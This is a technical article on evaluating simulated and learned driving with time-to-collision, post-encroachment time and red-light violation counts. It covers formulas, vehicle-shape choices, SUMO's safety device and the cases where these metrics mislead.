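# Time-to-collision and red-light violations as safety metrics for simulated and learned driving

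## What is being evaluated, and the kinds of measure in use

Researchers now use time-to-collision and red-light violations to measure how safely software drives vehicles. Time-to-collision, or TTC, is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current motion. A car closing at 5 m/s on another car 20 m ahead has a TTC of 4 seconds. A red-light violation occurs when a vehicle crosses the stop line while the signal for its movement is red, unless the rules allow it. Both measures are older than learned driving. *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models* (Gettman and Head, 2003), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, listed them among the candidates for measuring the safety of a simulated intersection.

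An evaluator computes time-to-collision and red-light violations from trajectories, meaning the position of each vehicle at each time step. The same program can therefore score both real traffic recorded on video and simulated traffic, but how to interpret the score depends on who or what controlled the vehicles.

### Three kinds of driver

The oldest kind is the rule-based vehicle in a microsimulator, which is software such as SUMO that simulates each vehicle individually. Rules determine how closely a vehicle follows the one ahead, which gaps in crossing traffic it accepts and when it changes lane. Engineers use microsimulators to test a signal plan or junction layout before building it.

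Learned traffic models do the same job with a neural network fitted to recorded trajectories instead of hand-written rules. The network produces the next positions of all the vehicles in the scene. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) uses such a network to control 1,026 vehicles at one signalised intersection. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition to simulate up to 128 road users at once over eight seconds.

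A learned planner drives a single car, while a recording, a set of rules or another learned model controls the traffic around it. Developers of automated cars report results on driving benchmarks, most of which test planners.

### Why crashes cannot be the score

The number of crashes, the obvious measure of safety, is too small and too noisy on real roads. Crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so a site that expects 100 crashes in a given period will usually record between 80 and 120. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) applies this to quiet intersections that average four crashes a year, where reaching that 20% precision takes 25 years of records. Three years of records give an expected 12 crashes and a usual range of 5 to 19, which is too wide to tell a dangerous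 intersection from an unlucky one. Waiting for more records does not help with a road that has not been built, as Gettman and Shelby point out in *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2009).

An evaluator can run a simulator for as many simulated years as they like, so the rarity of crashes is no longer a problem. A worse problem is that the developers of microsimulators assumed that drivers behave safely, and Gettman and Head describe the resulting models as "crash-free" by design. When such a model produces no crashes, that result follows from its rules and gives no information about the junction.

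A collision recorded in simulation may be an artefact. According to SUMO's *Safety* documentation, the program by default registers a collision whenever the gap between the front of one vehicle and the rear of the vehicle ahead falls below 2.5 m. The standard car-following rule should never let that happen, so the check serves to catch faults in the model. SUMO then moves the following vehicle to the next stretch of its route. A learned model that queues cars 2 m apart would therefore produce repeated "collisions" without any contact. SUMO checks for overlaps inside junctions only if the user switches that check on, so two cars could otherwise drive through each other there without being logged. Even with the check on, junction collisions can result from mistakes in the simulated road network or bugs in the model, as a SUMO developer who signs as Jakob warned a user on the project's mailing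 list.

Learned planners are a partial exception because they still hit things often enough in short test scenes for benchmarks to count at-fault collisions directly. This count detects gross failures, but it cannot distinguish between two planners that both finish every scene without contact, even if one of them came within half a metre of hitting something.

### From crashes to near misses

Traffic engineers faced the problem of rare crashes decades before researchers in simulated driving did, and they responded with surrogate safety measures, quantities computed from ordinary traffic that stand in for crashes. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) depicts the idea behind them as a pyramid, with undisturbed passages at the base, interactions and potential collisions above them, then near-crashes,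 and crashes at the tip. Events below the tip are more frequent, so counting them provides data sooner.

In the late 1960s, General Motors Research Laboratories began formal studies of what it called traffic conflicts, situations in which two road users would risk colliding if neither changed what they were doing. Observers stood at intersections and noted signs of conflict, such as hard braking and evasive manoeuvres. The Federal Highway Administration found about 20,000 conflicts for each crash. The method's weakness was that observers might disagree about what counted as hard braking.

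Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed replacing that judgement with a number, the time remaining until collision (TTC). Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, trace the concept to Hayward's work of 1971, which assumed that both road users keep their speed and heading, and scored each encounter by its lowest TTC. In 1977 Hydén suggested measuring TTC when one of the two starts to brake or swerve, a variant called time-to-accident that became part of the Swedish conflict technique. Nearly all studies that work from trajectories follow Hayward, for the purely practical reason that a program can find the lowest TTC far more easily than the moment when a driver reacted. Johnsson and Laureshyn think Hydén had the better theory, because by the time TTC reaches its minimum the road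 users have already avoided the crash.

### Open loop and closed loop

An evaluator can test a learned model in an open or closed loop, and this choice often matters more than the choice of metric. In an open-loop test, the model predicts the next few seconds from a recorded situation. The evaluator scores the prediction, then takes the next situation from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's own output becomes its next input. For example, the Waymo competition requires an entry to read the scene ten times a second, including the positions it has just produced. Montali and colleagues rule out an entry that computes all eight seconds at once from the starting situation.

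Closed loop is harder because errors build up. Suppose a model places a car 1 cm too far forward at each step of a tenth of a second. If the test resets to the recording after every step, the measured error is 1 cm. Without the reset, the error reaches 80 cm after eight seconds and 6 m after a minute, enough to carry the car over a stop line. *Enactor* (2026), a learned model of intersection traffic, ran for 4,000 seconds.

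That arithmetic assumes a constant error per step, which is the mild case. A model trained on human driving has seen few examples of a car 80 cm out of place, so its predictions tend to get worse as it drifts. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LaWanle* for a planner named garage at road junctions. They checked whether the point two seconds ahead on its plan fell outside a 1 m corridor around the path a human had driven. It did on 2–3% of frames when the car was at recorded positions, and on 12% when garage drove on from its own positions.

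The effect on a test score can be large. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded scenes, four leading planners produced acceptable turns in 86–95% of cases under a strict rule. When the same four drove by themselves in three closed-loop simulators, under a looser rule, they passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the planner and the simulator. A replay of the human drive passed 88–100%. The errors responsible were small. Rotating the car in place by 4° toward a planner's weak side as it entered the junction made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. Errors do not always build up, however. Gao and colleagues found that a drifting car usually steers back on straight road.

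Closed-loop results also depend on how the other vehicles behave. If they replay a recording, they never brake for the car under test, and Montali and colleagues note that such traffic looks far more aggressive than real drivers. A low TTC in a replayed scene may therefore be weak evidence about the planner, because a real driver behind it would have slowed down. Vehicles that follow simple car-following rules, by contrast, give way too readily. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the controller and the simulated vehicle dynamics also affect a closed-loop score, and recommends reporting at least one test of each type.

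### Four families of measure

**Displacement error** is the distance between predicted and recorded positions. The average displacement error takes the mean over all T time steps,

ADE = (1/T) Σ √((x_t − x̂_t)² + (y_t − ŷ_t)²),

where (x_t, y_t) is the recorded position and (x̂_t, ŷ_t) the predicted one. The final displacement error is the distance at the last step alone. If a prediction is off by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 m at four successive steps, the average error is 1.5 m and the final error 3 m. With this measure the evaluator learns how nearly the model reproduced what one particular driver did on one particular occasion.

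Distance from the recorded trajectory is a limited measure of driving quality. A driver approaching an amber light could reasonably stop or continue, so a model that chooses differently from the recorded driver gets a large error for acceptable driving. Bad driving can also produce a small error. If the recorded car stops 1 m before the line at a red light, predictions that stop 3 m before the line and 1 m past it both have a final error of 2 m, but only the second runs the light.

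Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared displacement error with closed-loop driving score for seven published planners. Lower error went with slightly better driving (rank correlation −0.36), but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.43), and seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relation. The planner with the lowest error had the second-worst driving score, and the planner with the best driving score ranked fourth on error.

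Displacement error works better for comparing versions of a single model. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for planners that receive repeated updates, found that changes in displacement error ranked updated versions of the planner PlanTF in much the same order as changes in closed-loop score (correlation 0.77). That makes displacement error a reasonable way to follow one model's training, but it is a poor way to certify the model for release. In the same benchmark, a check on average displacement error approved 6 of 12 updated versions, and all six scored below the original on every closed-loop measure, though for several the drop was within the noise.

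**Aggregate measures** are statistics over all vehicles, usually the distributions of speed and travel time. One example is comparing an average travel time of 29 seconds in the model with 30 seconds on the street. These measures show whether traffic as a whole flows as it should, which is mainly what an engineer timing signals needs.

To compare whole distributions, researchers often use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The evaluator sorts travel times into bins and finds the share of vehicles in each bin for both the real traffic and the model. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the real share to the model's share, with each bin weighted by its real share. It is zero when the distributions are identical. With two bins divided at 30 seconds, if 50% of real vehicles and 60% of the model's take less than 30 seconds,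 the divergence is about 0.02. The divergence has no upper limit and depends on the choice of bins and on which distribution comes first, so it is mostly useful for comparison with other values computed the same way.

**Interaction measures** describe pairs of road users, and the usual one is TTC. Evaluators typically count TTC events, which are encounters where TTC falls below a stated threshold. Ranjan and colleagues used 4 seconds. The count shows how often vehicles came close to hitting each other, which travel time and position error do not measure. Another interaction measure, post-encroachment time, is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and the next one entering it. It is suited to encounters where paths cross.

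**Rule-compliance counts** record breaches of traffic law, such as a car whose front crosses the stop line two seconds after the signal turned red. They show whether the model responds to signals and signs. Rule-compliance and TTC counts cannot replace each other, because a vehicle can run a red light on an empty road without a TTC event, and two vehicles can come within a second of colliding while obeying the law. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) reports both counts, along with KL divergences for speed and travel time.

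### Safe driving and human driving

A lower displacement error or KL divergence means a closer match to the recording, but the right value for TTC events and red-light violations depends on what the model is for.

Montali and colleagues give a planner's objectives as safety, comfort and progress. Progress must be included because a car that never moves runs no red lights. Given these objectives, the right number of red-light violations is zero, whatever the people in the training data did. The target for time-to-collision (TTC) events is low but not quite zero, since other drivers will sometimes cut in.

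A traffic simulator should be realistic, which Montali and colleagues define as matching the distribution of real driving. Real drivers follow too closely, and some run red lights. If 3 in every 1,000 drivers who arrive on red at some intersection run the light, a simulator in which nobody does is wrong, and so is one in which 30 do. A planner tested in traffic without violations never meets a red-light runner, so it looks safer than it is, even though the lack of violations is easily mistaken for a strength of the simulator. Montali and colleagues similarly reject the raw collision rate as a measure of realism, because it can be zero when vehicles stand still.

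Some scores mix the two targets. According to Wang and colleagues, the second version of NAVSIM does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene, so a planner can break such a rule and still get a perfect score.

A red-light violation rate taken from training data reflects human driving only if the data does. Ranjan and colleagues trained their model on traffic simulated in SUMO, where vehicles stop at red lights unless the user sets them not to. The safe and realistic rates for that model are therefore both zero, but about 15% of its vehicles ran the light.

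## Calculating time-to-collision from trajectories

A program calculates TTC for every pair of vehicles at every time step. For two cars in the same lane, TTC is the gap between them divided by how much faster the rear car is moving. At junctions the calculation needs more geometry, because paths cross at an angle and the vehicles' shapes affect whether and when they would touch.

### The data

The calculation requires each vehicle's position, velocity, heading, length and width at every time step. *Two Dimensional Time To Collision* (Jiao, 2023) provides free code for the general case that takes exactly these inputs. Heading is separate from velocity because a stationary car has no direction of travel, but its orientation still determines which rectangle of road it occupies.

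The evaluator has to know which point on the vehicle the position refers to. Jiao's code uses the centre, while *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) uses the middle of the front edge. Giving front-edge positions to code that expects centres shifts each vehicle's outline forward by half its length. The errors cancel for two equally long cars in one lane, but at a crossing they make TTC too short, by 0.25 s for 5 m cars travelling at 10 m/s.

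Many recordings contain only positions, so the evaluator must compute velocity from the change in position between frames, which amplifies noise. If each position has an independent error of 10 cm and frames are 0.1 s apart, the error in one car's velocity is about 1.4 m/s, and the error in the difference between two cars' velocities is about 2 m/s. Smoothing the positions over several frames before computing velocity reduces these errors.

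### Two vehicles in one lane

An intersection with 40 vehicles has 780 pairs at each time step, most of them too far apart to collide soon. A program can skip any pair separated by more than the TTC threshold multiplied by the highest plausible closing speed. For a car approaching a stationary queue at 15 m/s, a 4 s threshold gives a cutoff of 60 m.

A program can find which car leads by splitting the vector from car A to car B into a part along A's heading and a part across it. B is ahead if the part along the heading is positive, and in A's path if the magnitude of the part across is less than half the sum of the two cars' widths. On a bend, the program should measure distance along the lane instead.

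With x for the position of the front bumper, v for speed and l for the leader's length, the formula for a follower F and leader L is

TTC = (x_L − x_F − l_L) / (v_F − v_L), if v_F > v_L.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. If the follower drives at 15 m/s, the leader at 10 m/s, and the gap is 20 m, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the TTC is 4 s.

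If the follower is no faster than the leader, the closing speed is zero or negative and the formula does not apply. Behera and colleagues set TTC to infinity in that case, and SUMO leaves it undefined. Either convention works for counting events, but not for computing a meaningful average over all time steps. The program should also check whether the vehicles overlap before dividing. SUMO's current source code, as shown in its *LCOV* code coverage report, returns zero whenever no gap remains, even if the leader is pulling away.

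A common mistake is to measure the gap from centre to centre, which adds half of each vehicle's length and always makes traffic look safer than it is. With two 5 m cars, the 20 m gap becomes 25 m and TTC becomes 5 s instead of 4 s. The error equals the extra distance divided by the closing speed, so it is larger when the vehicles' speeds are similar, and is 5 s at a closing speed of 1 m/s. When the bumpers touch, TTC should be zero, but the centres of the cars in the example are still 5 m apart and the calculation gives 1 s.

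SUMO users can make the opposite mistake. The function that looks up a vehicle's leader returns the gap minus minGap, the clearance a follower keeps when stationary (2.5 m by default). For a 20 m gap, it returns 17.5 m, which at a closing speed of 5 m/s gives a TTC of 3.5 s instead of 4 s. In *Calculating time-to-collision*, a question to SUMO's mailing list, Nour (2022) correctly added minGap back before dividing.

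### Two dimensions

When two cars cross paths at a junction, neither is following the other, so the program must predict where both will go and find when they first touch. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026) gives a general formula for TTC but doesn't specify how to predict the motion. The usual assumption is constant velocity, meaning that each vehicle continues straight ahead at its present speed, though some variants also project acceleration. In Hayward's original wording, quoted in *New Algorithms for Computing the Time-to-Collision in Freeway Traffic Simulation Models* (Hou, List and Guo, 2014), the vehicles continue "at their present speed and on the same path", which could also mean following a curved lane.

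Constant velocity makes the problem easier because only relative motion matters. The program subtracts one vehicle's velocity from the other's, treats the first vehicle as stationary, and finds when the second vehicle's outline first touches the first's.

Circles give the simplest solution. Let r be the vector from the first centre to the second, w the second vehicle's velocity minus the first's, and R the sum of the two radii. The circles touch when |r + wt| = R. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in t, and TTC is its smaller root:

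TTC = [−r·w − √((r·w)² − |w|²(|r|² − R²))] / |w|².

Two circles that do not already overlap will not collide if r·w is zero or positive, because their centres are not approaching, or if the expression under the root is negative, because the circles pass without touching. *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration* (Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) uses this solution as its constant-velocity baseline.

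Rectangles fit a car much better. Jiao's *TwoDimTTC.py* (2022), the file that does the work in the code described above, handles them as follows:

1. Find the four corners of each vehicle from its centre, heading, length and width.
2. Subtract the second vehicle's velocity from the first's.
3. From each corner of the first vehicle, draw a line in the direction of this relative velocity and find where it meets the edges of the second vehicle. Divide the shortest such distance by the relative speed.
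4. Swap the vehicles and repeat.
5. Take the smaller of the two times, or infinity if no line meets an edge.

Step 4 matters because contact can involve the corners of only one vehicle. If the middle of a lorry's front hits a motorcycle, the lorry's corners pass on either side and only the motorcycle's corners meet an edge. The code marks overlapping vehicles with a negative value, but according to its comments, a slight overlap can instead produce a tiny positive TTC. The code includes a separate distance function to catch those cases.

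At constant velocity, the corner method gives the exact time-to-collision for rectangles directly. Hou and colleagues state that rectangles require a step-by-step simulation, but that applies to their version, which includes acceleration.

### Choosing a vehicle shape

The table compares shapes for cars 5 m long and 2 m wide. In the first case, a car at 15 m/s follows one at 10 m/s with a 20 m gap. The second case is the same, except that the slower car is in the next lane, 3.5 m to the side. In the third, two cars travel at 10 m/s on perpendicular paths, each with its centre 30 m from where the paths cross.

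| Shape | Same lane | Next lane | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 4.00 s | none | 2.65 s |
| Capsule | 4.00 s | none | 2.71 s |
| Circle through the corners (radius 2.69 m) | 3.92 s | 4.18 s | 2.62 s |
| Circle inside the outline (radius 1 m) | 4.60 s | none | 2.86 s |

The large circle sticks out 1.7 m on each side of the car, so it predicts a collision whenever one car overtakes another in the next lane. On a multi-lane approach, these false predictions could easily outnumber the real events. The small circle leaves out 1.5 m at each end of the car, so it overestimates TTC between cars in the same lane.

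A capsule is a rectangle with semicircular ends. Two capsules overlap when the shortest distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii, a test that *Dense Fiber Modeling for 3D-Polarized Light Imaging Simulations* (2019) applies to nerve fibres. Capsules are exact for bumper-to-bumper and side-to-side contact, but they round off the corners by up to 0.41 m on this car, so the test can miss a glancing blow.

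Some planners represent a car as a row of circles. *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025) uses two circles to check a vehicle against road edges, and *PaaS* (2023), a planner for the CARLA driving simulator, uses three or five. Using more circles fits the car's sides more closely. Three evenly spaced circles that just cover the example car stick out 0.30 m on each side, and five stick out 0.12 m. The circles also extend about half a metre beyond each bumper, which reduces the same-lane TTC from 4 s to about 3.8 s. Comparing two cars takes 9 circle tests with three circles each, or 25 with five.

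Reducing computing time matters for a planner that must check many possible paths while driving. An evaluator who scores finished trajectories usually has time to use rectangles, and can use circles first to rule out most pairs. Hou and colleagues recommend this combination. If the large circles never touch within the period of interest, neither do the vehicles. If the small circles touch, the vehicles collide at some moment between when the large circles first touch and when the small ones do, which are 2.62 s and 2.86 s in the crossing example.

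An articulated lorry needs to be represented by two rectangles, because the tractor and trailer can point in different directions. Behera and colleagues used 30 simulated cut-ins in front of a car to test a method that treats the two parts separately. It identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, compared with 7 for an earlier two-dimensional formula that assumes both vehicles have the same heading.

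### Time step and projection horizon

Many programs find TTC by moving both outlines forward in small steps and checking for overlap after each one. This works with any motion model, including those with curved paths, but the evaluator must choose the step size and the horizon (how far ahead to project).

If the time step is too long, vehicles can pass through each other between collision checks. *Parallel Multi-Hypothesis Algorithm for Criticality Estimation in Traffic and Collision Avoidance* (2020) uses a 20 ms step and a 2 s horizon. At that step, one vehicle would need a relative speed of 229 m/s to pass undetected through the side of another, or 313 m/s to pass through it lengthwise. These speeds are inversely proportional to the step, so at 0.1 s they are about 46 and 63 m/s, still above normal city speeds, but at 0.5 s they are only 9 and 13 m/s. Glancing contacts are missed at lower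 speeds because the vehicles overlap only briefly.

The overlap check itself can miss a collision. *Controlling Automated Vehicles on Large Lane-free Roundabouts (Extended Version)* (2023) checks whether any corner of one vehicle lies inside the other. But two cars can overlap in a plus shape with no corner inside either, as they do at 3.0 s in the crossing example. With a 0.5 s step, the corner check finds no overlap at 2.5, 3.0 or 3.5 s and misses the collision, while with a 0.1 s step it detects contact at 2.7 s.

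The separating axis test, which *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) uses for vehicles, avoids this problem. It projects both rectangles onto each of their edge directions, two per rectangle. The rectangles overlap exactly when their projections overlap in all four directions.

The horizon must be at least as long as the largest TTC the evaluator wants to count, so an evaluator using a 2 s horizon will miss a 3 s event. A longer horizon takes more computing time and relies more on the assumed motion. A car turning at 5 m/s on a 20 m radius is about 2.5 m from its straight-line projection after 2 s and nearly 10 m from it after 4 s. The exact formulas have no built-in horizon, so the evaluator discards values above the threshold.

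The spacing of the recorded frames also affects the minimum TTC, whichever method produces the values. TTC falls by a second for every second that two vehicles hold their speeds. With frames 1 s apart, which is SUMO's default, the lowest recorded TTC can be almost a second above the true minimum. With frames 0.1 s apart, the possible error is small compared with the usual thresholds.

### Dividing by the absolute difference of speeds

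Ranjan and colleagues print a simpler formula, in which d is the distance between two vehicles and v₁ and v₂ are their speeds:

TTC = d / |v₁ − v₂|.

Dividing the distance d by the absolute speed difference gives the correct time-to-collision when a faster vehicle follows a slower one along the same path and d is the bumper-to-bumper gap. But the absolute value removes the sign that distinguishes approaching from separating. If the leader drives at 15 m/s and the follower at 10 m/s, a 20 m gap gives 4 s even though the gap is growing. In ordinary traffic, leaders pull away about as often as followers catch up, so this could add many false events.

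The formula also leaves out direction of travel, so it can greatly overestimate the time to a collision. In the crossing example, both cars travel at 10 m/s, so the speed difference is zero and TTC is infinite, although they will collide in 2.65 s. Raising one car's speed to 10.5 m/s changes the result to 85 s. For two cars driving head-on at 10 and 12 m/s with 44 m between them, the formula gives 22 s, but the true value is 2 s.

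Ranjan and colleagues counted their events using SUMO's built-in device, not the printed formula. The device uses signed speeds and treats crossing vehicles separately, so anyone who implements the formula and compares the results with theirs could be misled.

A similar shortcut appears in commercial software. The method in Ansys' *simulation_framework::evaluator::TimeToCollisionCalculator Class Reference* (2025) keeps the sign of the speed difference but ignores the direction of travel when subtracting speeds, so it fails for crossing cars in the same way. It also identifies the vehicle ahead by comparing x-coordinates. On a road where traffic travels toward smaller x, it picks the wrong vehicle, so a car catching up with its leader gets no TTC and one falling behind gets a finite value.

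Dividing the distance between the vehicles' centres by the rate at which it shrinks, −(r·w)/|r|, corrects both errors in the printed formula. But this calculation does not account for whether the vehicles will touch, so oncoming cars that pass safely in their own lanes also receive a low TTC.

### SUMO's safety-measure device

SUMO's surrogate safety measure (SSM) device, described in the *SSM Device* documentation, attaches to individual vehicles and records their encounters with others. By default, it tracks vehicles within 50 m along the road network. An evaluator who raises the TTC threshold may need to raise this range too, since a 4 s threshold at 15 m/s requires 60 m.

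The device works along lanes instead of projecting outlines across the plane, and its formula depends on the type of encounter:

- **Following.** TTC is the gap divided by the follower's speed minus the leader's, if the follower is faster.
- **Crossing.** The device estimates when each vehicle will enter and leave the area where the lanes cross. If the second vehicle should arrive before the first has left, TTC is the second vehicle's distance to the area divided by its current speed. Otherwise there is no TTC.
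- **Merging.** The documentation gives the same rule as for crossing. The current SUMO source code also checks whether the second vehicle would run into the back of the first after the merge.
- **Oncoming in the same lane.** TTC is the distance between the fronts divided by the sum of the speeds.

For the crossing example above, this method gives 2.65 s, the same as the rectangles. In the documentation's sample log, a crossing pair about 25.5 m apart travels at 10.23 and 13.02 m/s. The device reports a TTC of 1.78 s, but the absolute-speed formula, which divides the distance by the difference of speeds, gives about 9 s.

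The device's TTC does not always match the one calculated from rectangles. The device treats all crossing lanes as perpendicular, and its estimated arrival times at a crossing account for current braking but not acceleration. Braking can therefore remove a crossing TTC that a constant-velocity calculation would still give. The device also does not detect sideways conflicts with traffic in neighbouring or opposite lanes, so if a learned model lets cars drift sideways until they nearly touch, the log shows no TTC event.

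For each logged encounter, SUMO's output gives the lowest TTC with its time, position and encounter type. A separate option writes TTC at every step. With default settings, SUMO logs an encounter if any of several measures crosses its threshold. The TTC threshold is 3 s, but a short post-encroachment time or a need for hard braking is enough on its own, so the log can include encounters that are not TTC events. To count only TTC events, an evaluator can request TTC alone or filter the log by each encounter's lowest TTC.

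If every vehicle carries a device, the same encounter can appear twice, once from each vehicle's side. SUMO has an option to exclude one side's encounter types, but it drops any encounter that matched an excluded type for even one step. If two crossing cars swap their expected order of arrival, the option can remove both records. Matching records by vehicle pair and time is a safer way to remove duplicates.

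The device's value can also be misleading when a program reads it during the simulation. Nour found that it differed from TTC calculated at each step, and the SUMO developer Jakob Erdmann explained that the device returns the lowest value so far across all of a vehicle's ongoing encounters. The reading therefore stays low after a close approach, even as the two cars move apart.

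## When time-to-collision gives the wrong answer

A correctly computed TTC can still misrepresent danger. The usual calculation assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and direction, and it ignores how hard they would hit. Because drivers brake, turn and respond to each other, TTC can be infinite when two cars are in serious danger and under two seconds when they are in no danger.

### Close following at equal speeds

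If two cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 5 m, their closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does nothing, the gap closes in √(2 × 5 / 6) ≈ 1.3 s, and the follower hits the leader at a relative speed of 28 km/h. Behera and colleagues quote a median driver response time of 1.38 s in daylight, so a typical driver would hit the car ahead before braking. *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a follower 1 m behind its leader is safe according to TTC.

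A learned traffic model that bunches its vehicles at matched speeds can therefore produce fewer TTC events than real traffic. An evaluator can detect this fault by comparing time gaps, where a time gap is the distance between two vehicles divided by the follower's speed. The two cars above have a time gap of 0.17 s. If both drivers brake equally hard from the same speed, they need the same braking distance, so the gap shrinks only by the distance the follower travels before reacting. At 30 m/s with a 1.38 s response time, that is 41 m. If the leader brakes to a stop and the follower can brake no harder, a time gap shorter than the response time ends in a collision.

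The time gap has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the leader's speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 15 m behind another, has a time gap of 1 s whether the leader is doing 15 m/s or 5 m/s, but TTC is infinite in the first case and 1.5 s in the second. Time gaps also stay short for as long as one car tailgates another, so they describe exposure to a sudden stop but don't pick out near misses, and an evaluator needs TTC as well.

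One measure combines them by assuming an emergency. The potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD) is the distance left between two cars after both brake to a stop at the same rate a, with the follower starting t_r seconds late:

PICUD = gap + (v_L² − v_F²) / (2a) − v_F t_r.

With the 1 s delay that Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues assumed, the pair at 30 m/s has a PICUD of 5 − 30 = −25 m, which means a crash. PICUD requires two assumed constants. At equal speeds the braking term cancels and PICUD is negative whenever the time gap is shorter than t_r, so the choice of t_r determines how much dense traffic looks dangerous.

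### Adding acceleration

Once the leader has started to brake, the program can include the braking in the prediction. With c for the closing speed and a for the follower's acceleration minus the leader's, the gap closes when gap = ct + ½at², which gives

TTC = (−c + √(c² + 2a·gap)) / a.

A follower is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a leader travelling at 10 m/s. If both hold their speed, the time-to-collision is 4 s. If the leader brakes at 4 m/s² and the follower doesn't brake, it falls to 2.15 s. When the quadratic equation for the collision time has a negative number under the square root, the follower will slow down enough to avoid contact.

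The formula holds only while both cars are moving, because it treats a braking car as if it would reverse after stopping. Suppose both cars start at 10 m/s with a 40 m gap, and the leader brakes at 4 m/s² while the follower keeps its speed. The formula gives a collision after 4.5 s. But the leader stops after 2.5 s, having travelled 12.5 m, so the follower has 52.5 m to cover and reaches it after 5.25 s. A program should check whether a car stops before the predicted collision and, if it does, keep that car stationary for the rest of the calculation.

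Acceleration is also hard to measure. Position errors of 10 cm in frames 0.1 s apart produce acceleration errors of about 24 m/s², several times what a car can achieve, so the data need heavy smoothing. Behera and colleagues averaged acceleration over ten samples, which delayed the signal by about 0.25 s. In their simulated collisions with articulated lorries, including acceleration helped little. At 1.38 s before impact, it lowered the mean error for rear-end collisions from 6.2% to 5.5% but raised it for sideswipes from 9.7% to 12.2%. The vehicles in those tests mostly held a constant acceleration, which should have favoured the version that assumes constant acceleration.

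Turning also complicates the prediction because the direction of acceleration rotates with the car. Nick Zinat Matin and colleagues criticise an earlier method for keeping that direction fixed. Their own method assumes that the driver holds the steering wheel at one angle and keeps constant pressure on the pedal, so the predicted path curves. They report more accurate collision times than a constant-velocity assumption gives, especially in turns, but their method has no convenient exact formula and needs a numerical search for each pair of vehicles.

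### Near misses where paths cross

Two cars, each 5 m long and 2 m wide, drive at 10 m/s on perpendicular paths. The second car enters the area where their paths cross 0.2 s after the first has left it, and their closest corners pass 1.4 m apart. The cars are never on a collision course, so constant-velocity TTC is infinite throughout, even though the second car would have hit the first if it had arrived a quarter of a second earlier.

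Post-encroachment time (PET) measures this margin, which is 0.2 s here. Because the evaluator reads both times from the finished trajectories, PET needs no prediction. It does need a known shared area, as *PRISMA* (2023) points out, so the program must first find where the strips of road covered by the two vehicles overlap. Two cars that narrowly pass each other in neighbouring lanes share no area and have no PET. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) considers PET less valid for car following. When one car follows another, both cover the same stretch of road, and PET is almost the same as the time gap between them.

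PET's main weakness is that it records the outcome after the drivers have reacted. If a driver brakes hard, stops just short of the crossing and waits, PET is long. *Modified-Emergency Index (MEI)* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases among 1,548 recorded conflicts between an automated car and another road user. In one, a car approached from the right as the automated car drove straight across. Anticipated collision time, a two-dimensional relative of TTC, fell to a minimum of 1.22 s. But PET was 8.2 s, because the other car entered the shared area long after the automated car had left.

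Cheng and colleagues count that as a danger PET missed, but they add that the other driver may have been waiting at a signal. If so, the driver was braking for a red light, and the 1.22 s value was a false alarm. An evaluator needs the signal state and the braking record to decide between the two interpretations.

PET can also be short when nothing was wrong. In another case from Cheng and colleagues, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path 0.9 s after the car had cleared it, which put the encounter among the most dangerous 1% by PET. The anticipated collision time never fell below 2.99 s, and the pedestrian walked at a steady pace. Cheng and colleagues call this a false alarm too. They are probably right if the pedestrian watched the car go by, but PET would also have been 0.9 s if the pedestrian had never noticed the car.

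Some researchers predict PET at every time step from current speeds. This predicted value, often called time advantage, is available before either road user reaches the crossing, so it registers a threatened near miss even if one of them then brakes. Unlike measured PET, however, it depends on a prediction. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues found that predicted PET fluctuated throughout a simulated lane change.

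### False alarms from straight-line projection

*HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at signalised junctions, lists turning, yielding and braking among the ordinary movements that violate TTC's assumptions. A car halfway through a left turn, at 5 m/s on a 10 m radius, briefly points at a vehicle waiting 15 m away. Its TTC is 3 s, but it will turn another 86° in that time.

Bends cause the same error between oncoming cars. Suppose two cars approach each other at 10 m/s in lanes with radii of 50 m and 53.5 m. If the program projects both along straight lines, their outlines collide, and the predicted time to collision shrinks to just under 1.6 s as they approach. When they are about 30 m apart, the predicted collision disappears, though both drivers have only followed the road.

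Queues matter most at a signalised junction. If a car brakes steadily at a rate a and stops a distance d behind a stationary vehicle, its gap at speed v is d + v²/(2a). Dividing by v gives

TTC = d/v + v/(2a), with a minimum of √(2d/a).

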